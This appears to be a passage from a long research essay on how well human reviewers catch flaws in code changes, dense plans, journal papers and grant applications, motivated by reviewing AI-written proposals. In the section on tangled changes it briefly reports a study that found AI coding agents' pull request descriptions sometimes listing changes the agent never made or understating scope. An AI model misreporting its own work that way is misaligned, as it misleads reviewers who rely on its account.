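Reviewers probably don't let a bug through in more than half of all files. The rate is high partly because the study counts only files that someone changed again, which leaves out code that never needed more work. The next change might also fix a bug that is older than the review, or adapt the file to a new requirement. Two experienced developers checked 384 commits and agreed with almost all the labels, which confirms that the keywords pick out commits about fixing things, but not that the previous reviewer could have caught the problem.

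Position explains only about 0.05% of the variation in this measure (a correlation of 0.022). Files with a latent bug had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position, so comparing the first and thirtieth positions partly compares pull requests of every size with very large ones.

Alphabetical order also tends to group files by type. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that files near the top may more often be core code that many other parts use, which is more prone to bugs wherever it appears. This would hide part of any attention effect, while other naming habits could exaggerate it. The results were similar for program code alone, but they did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often it changed. Such a noisy measure would also shrink a real effect, so the small difference neither contradicts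 the experiment nor adds much support.

In the study, latent bugs were most common in pull requests with two or three files, at over 60%. The rate fell to 35.1% at ten files and rose back above 59% at twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. That is possible, but attention should change gradually with size, so the deep dip at ten files could also reflect something unusual about changes of that size, such as bulk edits in a few projects. Small pull requests may often be repairs to troublesome code that soon needs another repair. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

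The figures on comments are more reliable because they do not depend on the bug labels. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten additional files. Comments become sparser as a change grows, as one would expect if review time grows more slowly than the change.

After adjustment for the size of the pull request, files with a latent bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". Comments may still help, because complicated code attracts both comments and bugs, and the commented files might have had even more bugs without the review. But a team can't treat a busy comment thread as a sign that a file is sound.

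### Time on task and the one-hour limit

Reviewers usually reach the last file late in a sitting, so tiredness could explain part of the position effect. Advice on code review often includes a limit of 60 to 90 minutes per sitting. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* sets the limit at 60 minutes, saying that performance in any activity requiring concentration starts to drop after about an hour, but it cites no study.

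*Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) includes a curve of defects found over time, credited to Dunsmore. According to its caption, after 60 to 90 minutes "our ability to find defects drops off precipitously". Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), reports an experiment with the same pattern. In it, 41 third-year computer science students had up to two hours to find ten defects in about 200 lines of Java. They each found roughly one defect every ten minutes for the first hour, but averaged only half a defect in the remaining time.

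Tiredness is one of several possible explanations for the plateau. After an hour, the average student had found about six of the ten defects, and one of the other four was never found by anyone. Many students also stopped soon afterwards, since the average inspection lasted 77 minutes in one group and 80 in the other. The random-search formula, which assumes that nobody tires, predicts that the average student would find slightly less than one more defect in the remaining time. The actual average was only a little lower, at half a defect, and the remaining defects were probably harder to find than most.

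How the students read could explain the rest. Dunsmore found that they mostly read the code in the order given, and that many then reread it. A first reading would yield defects at a steady rate, and a second would yield few. The nine students who found eight or nine defects also finished sooner, in 71 minutes on average, compared with 89 for the seven who found four or fewer. The end of the curve therefore reflects the weaker reviewers more than the beginning does. To isolate the effect of tiredness, an experimenter would have to give rested and tired reviewers the same code, new to both groups.

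Psychologists have studied tiredness of this kind since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Breaks and performance feedback reduce or remove the decline, but Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention made no difference. Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at detecting signals or just need more evidence before they report one.

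These experiments do not support a limit of 60 to 90 minutes either. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Code reviewers can slow down, reread a line or take a break, whereas people watching a clock cannot control its pace and have only a moment to catch each signal. If the two tasks were alike, an hour of review would be far too long.

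Breast cancer screening is closer to review in that the experts set their own pace and take breaks when they like. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The experts detected cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Since they found just as many cancers, the recalls they avoided were false alarms. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it was not just a result of faster experts working for longer.

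Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became stricter about what counted as suspicious, without getting worse at seeing it. In other settings, a stricter criterion can reduce detections. In a Norwegian programme they discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancer detections also fell by 5%. They also report that airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

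None of these tasks resembles reading a long proposal, in which later parts build on earlier ones and a reviewer who stops following the argument can't start fresh with the next image. The results do make it unlikely that skilled people generally get worse after an hour of self-paced work. Taking a break after an hour is harmless, but no one has shown that an hour is a threshold. Such a break wouldn't prevent the position effect either. The developers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment had the first file on screen for less than nine minutes and the last for about six, so most probably finished all five files in under an hour.

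### Changing the order

If attention is highest at the top, a team could put the riskiest files there. Bagirov and colleagues tested a simple version of this by putting the files with the most changed lines first. Using past reviews, they scored each order by 1 divided by the position of the first file that had received a comment, averaged over all reviews. Alphabetical order scored 0.538 and the new order scored 0.560. The gain was larger for files written in Kotlin, from 0.448 to 0.538.

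Past comments are an imperfect test because reviewers made them while looking at an alphabetical list, which favours alphabetical order. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a file with more changes gives reviewers more to comment on, whether or not it contains a defect. The most relevant files were those that reviewers passed over in the first round and commented on only later. For these files, the scores were 0.364 and 0.370, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether reviewers who see the new order find more defects.

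Moving one file up moves another down, so reordering improves detection overall only if the team can predict which files contain flaws. In the experiment, moving the file with the corner-case defect from last to first raised detection of that defect by 25 percentage points, but the researchers already knew where it was. For an AI-written change, a team could use edit size or a file's bug history as a guide, though neither is likely to identify a routine file with a small mistake.

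Files could also be ordered by dependency, so that a function appears next to the code that uses it. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and 66% wanted related files together or an order they could set themselves. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of GitHub reviews in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest change or the tests. If related files are grouped, the groups still need an order. Fregnan and colleagues kept links between distant files to a minimum, so their experiment can't show whether grouping would help.

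Two people reviewing the same proposal could start from opposite ends, which requires no prediction about where the flaws are. Suppose that they work independently and match the detection rates for the corner-case defect, 61% at the top and 36% at the bottom. If both start at the top, at least one of them finds a flaw in the first file 85% of the time and a flaw in the last file 59% of the time, for an average of 72%. If they start from opposite ends, the figure is 75% for either file, which raises the average by only three points but the rate for the last file by sixteen.

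In the English breast screening programme, two experts examine each woman's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a large trial in the programme, points out that if both experts work through a batch in the same order, both will be tired when they reach the same women. Reversing the order for one of them had no effect in short sessions. This may be because the experts' detection didn't decline during those sessions, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit in code review, where detection did differ between the first file and the last.

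## Dense text and flaws spread across distant parts

A reviewer can see a distributed flaw only by comparing two or more separate parts of a proposal, each of which looks fine alone. The corner-case defect in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues was a mismatch between a comment and the code directly beneath it, so a reviewer could see both halves at once. In a longer proposal, the two halves may be many pages apart. Dense text can contain more distributed flaws because more of its claims depend on one another. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of two plans of equal length may miss more flaws in the one with more conditions and cross-references.

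### A four-hour limit on page 4

Suppose an AI system drafts a 30-page plan for moving a hospital's patient records to new servers. Page 4 limits each outage to four hours. In the timetable on page 22, staff disconnect the system at 22:00, copy the data for three hours, run checks for ninety minutes and then reconnect, so the records would be offline for four and a half hours. The limit and the timetable are each reasonable on their own.

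To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to remember the limit eighteen pages later, realise that the checks count as time offline, add the two durations and compare the total with the limit. A reviewer who gets each of these four steps right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will catch the flaw only 41% of the time. The plan could also become denser without getting longer. For example, the limit could be four hours, or six at weekends if the emergency department has agreed, and checks could count only if doctors can't read the records while they run. The reviewer would then also need to know which day the move falls on, whether the department agreed and whether doctors can read the records during the checks, and the answers may be on three other pages.

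A text with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each claim can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. If a reviewer took ten seconds to compare two claims, checking every pair would take this long:

| Claims | Pairs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 32 minutes |
| 40 | 780 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80 | 3,160 | 8 hours 47 minutes |

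Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs, whether the plan has twice as many pages or each page has twice as many claims. Some flaws involve more than two claims. The timetable flaw involves three (the limit, the copying time and the checking time), and 40 claims form 9,880 groups of three.

No reviewer checks every pair, and most pairs can't conflict, so the pair count is only an upper limit on the work. If each claim were linked to only three others, 40 claims would have 60 links and 80 claims would have 120, and the necessary checking would grow only in proportion to length. But proposals often don't mark these links. Unless the timetable has a cross-reference to page 4, the reviewer has to think of making that comparison, out of hundreds of possible ones.

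The random-search model also suggests that length should reduce detection of distributed flaws proportionally more than detection of local ones, which are visible in a single part. Suppose a reviewer catches a distributed flaw only by noticing two relevant passages, and notices each independently of the other. The detection rate is then the square of the rate for a local flaw. For a reviewer with one hour, going from 200 lines to 800 cuts detection of local flaws from 50% to 16%, and of distributed flaws from 25% to 2.5%. The real drop is probably less steep, since a reviewer who has noticed a limit may look for places that break it.

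### How many variables people can combine

Comparing distant parts takes working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested its limits in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another, as when a drug helps young patients more than old ones. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on a third variable, such as the dose. The researchers chose these problems because people have to consider all the variables together and can't easily solve them piece by piece.

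According to UQ News (2005), the University of Queensland's news service, the participants were 30 academics who had to complete written descriptions of interactions to match a set of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. One comment at the four-way level was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

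The result applies to judgements that people can't break into steps. A lawyer can still review a contract clause with five conditions by taking notes and checking the conditions one at a time, and people who know a field well can treat a familiar combination as a single item, which psychologists call chunking. It is unclear how many of the comparisons in an ordinary proposal can't be broken into steps, and the participants weren't looking for errors in someone else's work.

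### Swapped arguments in small and large changes

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) measured flaw detection directly in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*. Their 50 participants, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three real changes to the text editor jEdit, in which the researchers had planted extra defects. Participants reviewed a small change first, then two larger ones in random order. They worked in a web browser with no time limit and reported only errors that would make the program behave wrongly. Afterwards, 45 of them took a memory test that required remembering a series of letters while doing arithmetic.

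One of the two larger changes had more than twice as many lines as the other, but fewer separate parts and a lower cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. The pair counts and percentages below follow from the averages that Baum and colleagues report.

| | Small change | Longer change | Denser change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lines shown** | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| **Separate parts** | 3 | 15 | 21 |
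| **Possible pairs of parts** | 3 | 105 | 210 |
| **Cyclomatic complexity** | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| **Average review time** | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| **Local defects found** | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |
| **Distributed defects found** | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |

Defects vary in difficulty, so the researchers based their main comparison on one type that appeared in both the small change and the longer one. In the small change, a function takes a column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that calls it passes them in reverse order. The function and the call are in different files, and neither looks wrong alone. Of the 50 developers, 38 (76%) found this defect. The longer change contained two defects of the same type, and developers found them 35% of the time.

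Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the lower detection rate in the longer change. The small change always came first, but participants found the swapped arguments about as often when the longer change was their last review (36%) as when it came before the other large one (34%). Only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three. Those who dropped out had done worse on the small change, so detection in the larger changes might have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

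Across all planted and original defects, detection of local defects fell from 50% in the small change to 38% in the two larger changes combined, while detection of distributed defects fell from 76% to 27%. The squared formula predicts a steeper fall for distributed defects, but these results are only weak evidence for it because the small change had just one distributed defect, which may have been easy to find.

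Developers spent about 6.9 seconds per line on the denser of the two larger changes and 2.9 on the longer one, yet they found 35% of the defects in each. If only time per line mattered, they should have done better on the denser change. They may have spent the extra time working out how its parts fitted together. But the two changes contained different defects, and much of the longer one was moved code, which a reviewer can skim. Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity, since the two usually rise together.

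### Memory scores and distributed defects

Participants with better memories tended to find modestly more distributed defects, which is consistent with the idea that memory limits cause people to miss them. The correlation between memory score and the number of distributed defects found was 0.24 on Kendall's scale, which compares the rank order of participants on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1. For local defects, it was −0.01. Baum and colleagues suggest, based on the scatter of results, that a good memory is necessary but not sufficient for finding many distributed defects.

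The evidence for this link is not strong. The study had only six distributed defects, and the result was significant (p = 0.019) partly because the researchers tested only for a positive correlation. They did not test whether 0.24 was reliably different from −0.01. Participants also scored unusually well on the memory test, with a median of 45 out of 50, so differences between people near the top were hard to measure. That may have hidden part of the effect.

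Review time was more strongly associated with finding distributed defects than memory was. In the researchers' regression, ten extra points on the memory test were associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six defects, as were 40 extra minutes of reviewing. Time also correlated more strongly with finding distributed defects (0.44) than local ones (0.28). This could be because comparing parts takes time, or because more motivated participants both reviewed for longer and made more comparisons.

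Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that larger changes reduced detection most among participants with low memory scores, as would be expected if those changes simply overloaded people's memories. Participants may instead have decided that a large change did not deserve the effort. Better tools for keeping track of links would help an overloaded reviewer but might do little for one who has stopped trying.

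The experiment also tested whether putting related parts next to each other helps. Eighteen participants compared a good order with a bad one, both of which kept each file whole. The median was 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). When the orders could split files, the good one had a higher median but a slightly lower average. The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants for this part, so they could easily have missed a useful effect. They also cite experiments by Dunsmore in which a reading technique designed for distributed defects had no significant effect on the share of defects found.

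A direct test of density would give reviewers proposals of equal length, vary how many of the claims depend on each other, and count the planted flaws that reviewers miss. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so there is much less evidence on density than on length.

### Unrelated changes in one pull request

Programmers often put a bug fix, a new feature and some tidying into one pull request, which researchers call a tangled change. Suppose two unrelated tasks have ten parts each. Each task has 45 possible pairs of parts, so reviewing the tasks separately leaves 90 pairs to consider. Reviewing them together leaves 190, and the extra 100 all combine parts from different tasks. A reviewer could ignore those 100 pairs after working out which part belongs to which task, but that work is part of the review.

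*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes two ways in which tangled changes, where unrelated edits are submitted together, could make reviewers less accurate. The extra material could distract a reviewer from a real defect, or it could make sound code look suspicious, causing a false alarm. The earlier work it cites mostly measured understanding. In that work, developers reported that tangled changes were a problem, and students did better on review-related tasks, in about the same time, when researchers had separated the changes. The paper's own experiment, with 28 people, linked separating the changes to fewer false alarms.

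*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a case-control study of Google's Chromium OS, compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. Defects were more likely to escape when a change affected several directories (folders) and less likely to escape when the review took longer to conclude. The researchers connect the directory result to tangled changes, which combine unrelated edits, and recommend spending extra time on them.

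The number of directories is only a rough sign of mixed purposes. Renaming a widely used function affects many directories but has one purpose, while a fix and an unrelated feature may be in the same directory. Flaws spread across distant parts of the code, or reviewers' unfamiliarity with some of it, would therefore explain the finding about as well as tangling does.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of AI coding agents' pull requests on GitHub combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. The study attributes this partly to broad instructions, so developers might avoid much of it by assigning one small task at a time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) speculates, more favourably, that agents' pull requests may merge sooner because they are more focused. But quick merging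 could have other causes, including less careful review, and the same study found that these pull requests attracted more comments than human ones.

Reviewers depend on a pull request's description to know what belongs in it, so a mismatch between the description and the code is a flaw spread across both. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in 1.7% of agents' pull requests. Some descriptions understated the scope of the change, and others listed changes the agent had not made. The study suggests checking for an empty change, a description too short for the amount of code, and leftover template text. These checks don't require close reading, but they would miss a full and plausible description that was wrong about one file.

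Pull requests with serious mismatches took 3.5 times as long to merge, a delay of around 40 hours each. This suggests that reviewers often noticed something was wrong, though most of the delay was probably waiting time. The figure does not measure how many mismatches reviewers missed.

### Embedded clauses and rare words in contracts

The best experiments on dense prose use legal language and measure what readers understand and remember, not which flaws they find. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson compared contracts totalling about 3.5 million words with newspapers, film scripts, academic papers and other writing. According to a 2022 account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they then gave non-lawyers either legal text or versions that differed in particular features but kept the same meaning.

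Center-embedding, in which a writer interrupts a sentence with another clause before finishing it, did the most harm. In one of their examples, a 22-word definition separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from its verb. The reader has to hold the first half of the sentence in mind while taking in the definition. The researchers' easier version finishes the sentence first and puts the definition afterwards. At 51 words, it is slightly longer than the 47-word original. Replacing rare words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" also helped readers. Passive verbs and unusual capital letters did not affect difficulty. *What did I sign?*, a related conference paper, likewise found that center-embedding reduced recall more than the passive voice did.

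Expertise helps with such text but does not remove the difficulty. In a later experiment, reported in MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*, more than 100 lawyers read contract passages written in either legal or plain English.

| | Recall of legal English | Recall of plain English |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-lawyers** | about 38% | 45% to 50% |
| **Lawyers** | about 45% | more than 50% |

The figures for non-lawyers come from the earlier study. Lawyers remembered about as much of the legal version as non-lawyers remembered of the plain one, so simpler wording improved recall roughly as much as legal training did. Lawyers also understood the plain version better than the legal one.

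These experiments come close to varying density at constant length, but they changed the arrangement of the content rather than the amount. Both versions of the severance sentence contain the same condition and definition. A contract with twice as many exceptions would be a different task for a reviewer, and rewriting it in plain English would leave every exception in place. The hospital's limit on time offline could be written in simple sentences and still conflict with a timetable eighteen pages later.

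Poor recall also need not mean poor review, because a lawyer checking a contract can reread any clause. But the lawyer must remember that the clause exists and may affect the one they are reading. A reader who has forgotten more than half of a passage seems likely to miss some of those connections. No one in these experiments had to find a contradiction, so the recall scores cannot be used to estimate how often lawyers reviewing contracts would detect one.

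## What journal and grant reviewers catch, and when they stop looking

In several trials, medical journals planted errors in whole research papers and sent them to their own reviewers. The average share of serious errors that reviewers reported ranged from less than a tenth to about a third, depending on the trial.

### Nine major errors in each paper

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), a large trial at the *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published reports of randomised trials. They chose studies of medical records and communication so that a doctor from any specialty could judge them. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each.

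*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported which errors the 607 reviewers had found. The average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of journal publishing. If every reviewer had been equally likely to find each error, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4, so some reviewers were more skilled or tried harder.

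In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation most often, where something other than chance influences who goes into which group. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, especially those about the study's context. Reviewers can often spot biased randomisation, a textbook fault, from the methods section alone, but recognising a problem of context may require knowledge that the paper leaves out.

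Training helped a little. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-study package. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors and the self-study group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers, and they took about as long. Six months later the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for earlier performance. The highest group average in the trial was 3.37. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

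Adding a reviewer with the right specialist knowledge may help more than giving reviewers a checklist. In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled randomised trials and found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript, while a checklist did not. Only two trials tested each intervention, and they measured manuscript quality, not how many errors reviewers caught.

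Two earlier trials gave similar detection rates. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published a trial in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses (25%). Richard Smith, the journal's editor, reported in his 1997 editorial *Peer review* that nobody had spotted more than five and 16% had spotted none. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and detection did not differ significantly between groups. This is some evidence that artificial conditions did not cause the low rates, although the unaware group was small.

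In the other trial, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) put ten major and thirteen minor errors into an invented report on a migraine treatment. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and got 203 reviews back. On average, reviewers found about 34% of the major errors. 68% of reviewers missed that the report's conclusions did not follow from its results.

### A letter listing three fatal flaws

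These figures count the errors that reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Smith (2015), in *The peer review drugs don't work*, used the trial with eight planted errors to argue for scrapping review before publication. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* (Greenhalgh and Wells) that she had been one of the trial's unsuspecting reviewers. She recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted, which they never asked her to do. She is sure that many reviewers would have done the same and stopped there.

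Greenhalgh has a point about incentives, since a journal reviewer works for free and one fatal flaw is enough to justify rejection. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough flaws to recommend rejection. But if Greenhalgh's three flaws were among the eight planted ones, even her shortened list included more of them than the average reviewer's.

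The lack of long error lists in that trial isn't evidence that reviewers stopped early either. Suppose that every reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each of the eight errors, independently, and reported everything they found. Only about one of 221 reviewers would then find six or more, with a 39% chance that none of them would. The same assumptions predict that 10% of reviewers would find nothing, and the actual share was 16%. Those reviewers can't have stopped because they had found enough planted errors, though they may have rejected the paper for some other reason.

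If early stopping explained most of the missed errors, reviewers who recommended publication should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection, because they had no reason to stop. Baxt and colleagues found the opposite:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reject** | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| **Revise** | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| **Accept** | 15 | 17% | 12% |

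Among the *BMJ* reviewers, too, those who recommended rejection found more errors. More than 60% of them mentioned biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. No revision can repair biased randomisation after a trial has finished, so a reviewer who noticed it would have had a strong reason to mention it.

Early stopping can't explain why the reviewers who wanted to publish reported so few errors, but this comparison doesn't rule it out among those who rejected the paper. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so the rejecting group contains the better detectors, and their complete lists might have been even longer. To measure the effect of early stopping, a journal would have to ask some reviewers to list every error they find, whatever their verdict.

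### Low counts without a rejection

In another trial, almost every reviewer who received the version of a paper with a positive result wanted to publish it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarises this experiment, in which Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) invented a study of antibiotics after surgery and wrote two versions of the report. In one version a treatment worked better, and in the other there was no difference. Both had identical methods sections and the same five planted errors. The researchers sent one version or the other to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned a review.

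Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors (8%), and 97.3% recommended publication. Reviewers of the no-difference version found 0.85 (17%), and 80.0% recommended publication. With so few rejections, hardly any reviewers could have stopped early because they had already decided to reject the paper. Detection rates were lower than in the *BMJ* trials, probably in part because the errors were harder to spot. Science News' *Journal bias* describes them as subtle mistakes that only a careful, trained reader would find. The reviewers had agreed to take part and knew that a test paper might arrive within the year, but they didn't know which paper it was.

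Reviewers who read the positive version thus reported fewer errors and gave its methods section a higher score, although that section was the same in both versions. They may have read a paper with a plausible and welcome result less closely, or noticed problems and considered them too small to mention. In signal detection theory, the first would be a loss of sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion for objecting.

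Science News also describes an older experiment in which Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, and his colleagues gave Scandinavian reviewers the same paper in either English or their own language. Reviewers rated the English version higher and missed more of its planted errors. They may have associated English with better research, or found errors harder to spot in a second language.

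In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't both be true. They did not ask for a verdict on the paper. It contained 39 discrepancies, all present before the experiment. One table gave a percentage of 18.1 for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for 0.5%. Another reported a drop from 1,546 to 1,539 as 29.3 instead of 7.

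Most of these were distributed flaws. Readers missed 95.3% of them, 62% of readers found none, and 82% missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy. The paper also implied that a patient had a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values, and none of the 260 readers noticed.

Half of the participants were medical students, and the median reported reading time was 20 minutes, so the rate for journal reviewers should be higher. But published researchers who spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. One participant found 26 of the 39, so most of them could be found. Reading time was only weakly correlated with success (0.22).

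How the readers spent their time may explain more. The researchers had told them to look for discrepancies, but many later said they had been comparing the two treatment groups or thinking about possible conclusions. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many of these readers never began the kind of checking that would have revealed the flaws, rather than stopping it too soon.

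Cole and colleagues had already challenged the journal over this paper, so they were not neutral about it. Reviewers of their own study caught a problem in the scoring. The original list of discrepancies included statistically significant differences that lacked the usual asterisk, but these did not meet the study's strict definition of a discrepancy. The researchers removed most of them from the analysis.

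Similar errors are common in published work. *The present and future of peer review* cites a finding that 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. This figure doesn't show what share of such errors reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many they caught before publication.

### Enough to reject, too little to repair

Reviewers who miss some of a paper's errors may still recommend rejecting it. A reader who commented on Smith's article online calculated that the *BMJ* reviewers had recommended rejecting the three papers by about 1,000 votes to 300, and argued that counting the errors they listed missed the point. For the first paper the ratio was 2.1 to 1, so about a third of reviewers did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors. That is still a better record than a 29% detection rate suggests. These votes alone don't measure accuracy,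 though, because reviewers never saw sound versions of the papers, so we don't know how often they would have rejected those too.

A rejection ends the process only if the author doesn't resubmit. An author who corrects the 2.58 errors that an average reviewer lists and resubmits the paper still has more than six left. If a new reviewer found 29% of the remaining errors each time, it would take seven rounds in all to get below one, and probably more in practice, since the easiest errors would be found first. An AI system can produce a corrected version in minutes, so its users may go through many rounds. A reviewer who stops after the first fatal flaw has reason enough to reject the proposal, but the comments are a poor guide to what still needs fixing.

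More reviewers would help, but some errors are hard for everyone to find. Three independent reviewers who each catch 29% of errors would together catch 64% only if every error were equally easy to find. Although the 260 readers of the heart study found two discrepancies that the researchers had overlooked, all of them missed the patient with the negative score.

### Longer manuscripts and review time

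None of these trials varied the length of the paper, so they can't show whether reviewers find a larger share of the errors in shorter papers. Smith recalled in 2015 that the paper with eight planted errors was 600 words long. If so, reviewers missed three-quarters of the errors in a text that takes about three minutes to read. But he also recalled sending it to 300 reviewers, when the trial had 420, so the word count may be wrong too.

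Journal reviewers usually have more time per word than that reader who had an hour for an 800-line pull request. *A billion-dollar donation* cites surveys in which reviewers reported spending 5 to 8.5 hours on a manuscript. The main text of papers in the *Nature*-family collection averages 8,820 words, so a reviewer who spent five hours on a paper of that length would have about a minute for every 30 words. These times are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide for reviewers, cites an average of 2.7 hours at one public health journal.

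It is unclear how much extra time would help reviewers catch errors. The guide cites one study in which reviews that took four hours or more were of higher quality, and another that found no improvement after three hours. Reviewers in such studies chose how long to spend, and the studies measured the quality of reports rather than the share of errors caught. A plateau would fit the training trial, in which trained reviewers found more errors without taking longer. This suggests that a lack of knowledge had limited them more than a lack of time.

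Whether reviewers do more work on longer papers is a separate question. *No time for that now!* compares reviews from the Covid-19 pandemic with other reviews and gives average lengths for three groups of articles. The last row below is the second row divided by the first.

| | Covid articles | Other articles during the pandemic | Articles before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article length (pages)** | 14.2 | 20.2 | 23.4 |
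| **Review reports (words)** | 2,779 | 3,015 | 3,262 |
| **Words of review per page** | 196 | 149 | 139 |

The articles in the last group were 65% longer than the Covid articles, but their review reports were only 17% longer. Covid research was urgent and went through a single round of review, so the Covid figures may differ for reasons other than length. Between the two non-Covid groups, articles were 16% longer and reports 8% longer. This is consistent with the pattern in software, where effort rises more slowly than size. The evidence for a similar pattern in journals is weak, because it consists of three averages and reviewers can spend a long time reading an article and still write a short report.

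In a letter titled *Reviewer's dilemma when facing a 'voluminous' manuscript*, Matsubara (2025) proposes that journals ask authors to shorten overly long or badly organised papers before review and state the word count when inviting reviewers. Knowing the word count could help busy reviewers decide which invitations to accept, but Matsubara doesn't test whether either measure would help them catch more problems. Kevin Boudreau surveyed the randomised experiments on review at journals, conferences and funders in a chapter revised in January 2026, and he describes the causal research as limited.

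### Shorter grant applications

Funders control length more strictly than most journals do. In 2010 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cut the research plan in its main type of grant application from 25 pages to 12. That could have given reviewers more time per page, or removed details they needed to find a flaw in the method. No published study seems to have tested how the cut changed the share of weaknesses reviewers caught.

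*Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Herbert, Graves and colleagues, 2015), an Australian study, compared decisions based on long and short versions of the same 72 applications. Official panels of 12 people had judged each application from about 100 pages. A panel of seven that read only the nine-page research proposal and the applicants' track record matched the official decisions 72% of the time. Two reviewers who read only the nine pages and never met matched them 74% of the time.

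As with the NeurIPS committees, chance alone would produce much of this agreement. Two panels that each funded a random fifth of the applications would agree on 68% of them. We also can't assume the official decisions were correct, because a second official panel might have disagreed with the first about as often. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that the other 90 or so pages improved the decisions, and it can't show whether they helped reviewers find flaws.

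Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications in a close imitation of the NIH process. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed on how much a given number of weaknesses should affect a score. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the applications may have been too similar in quality for much agreement to appear.

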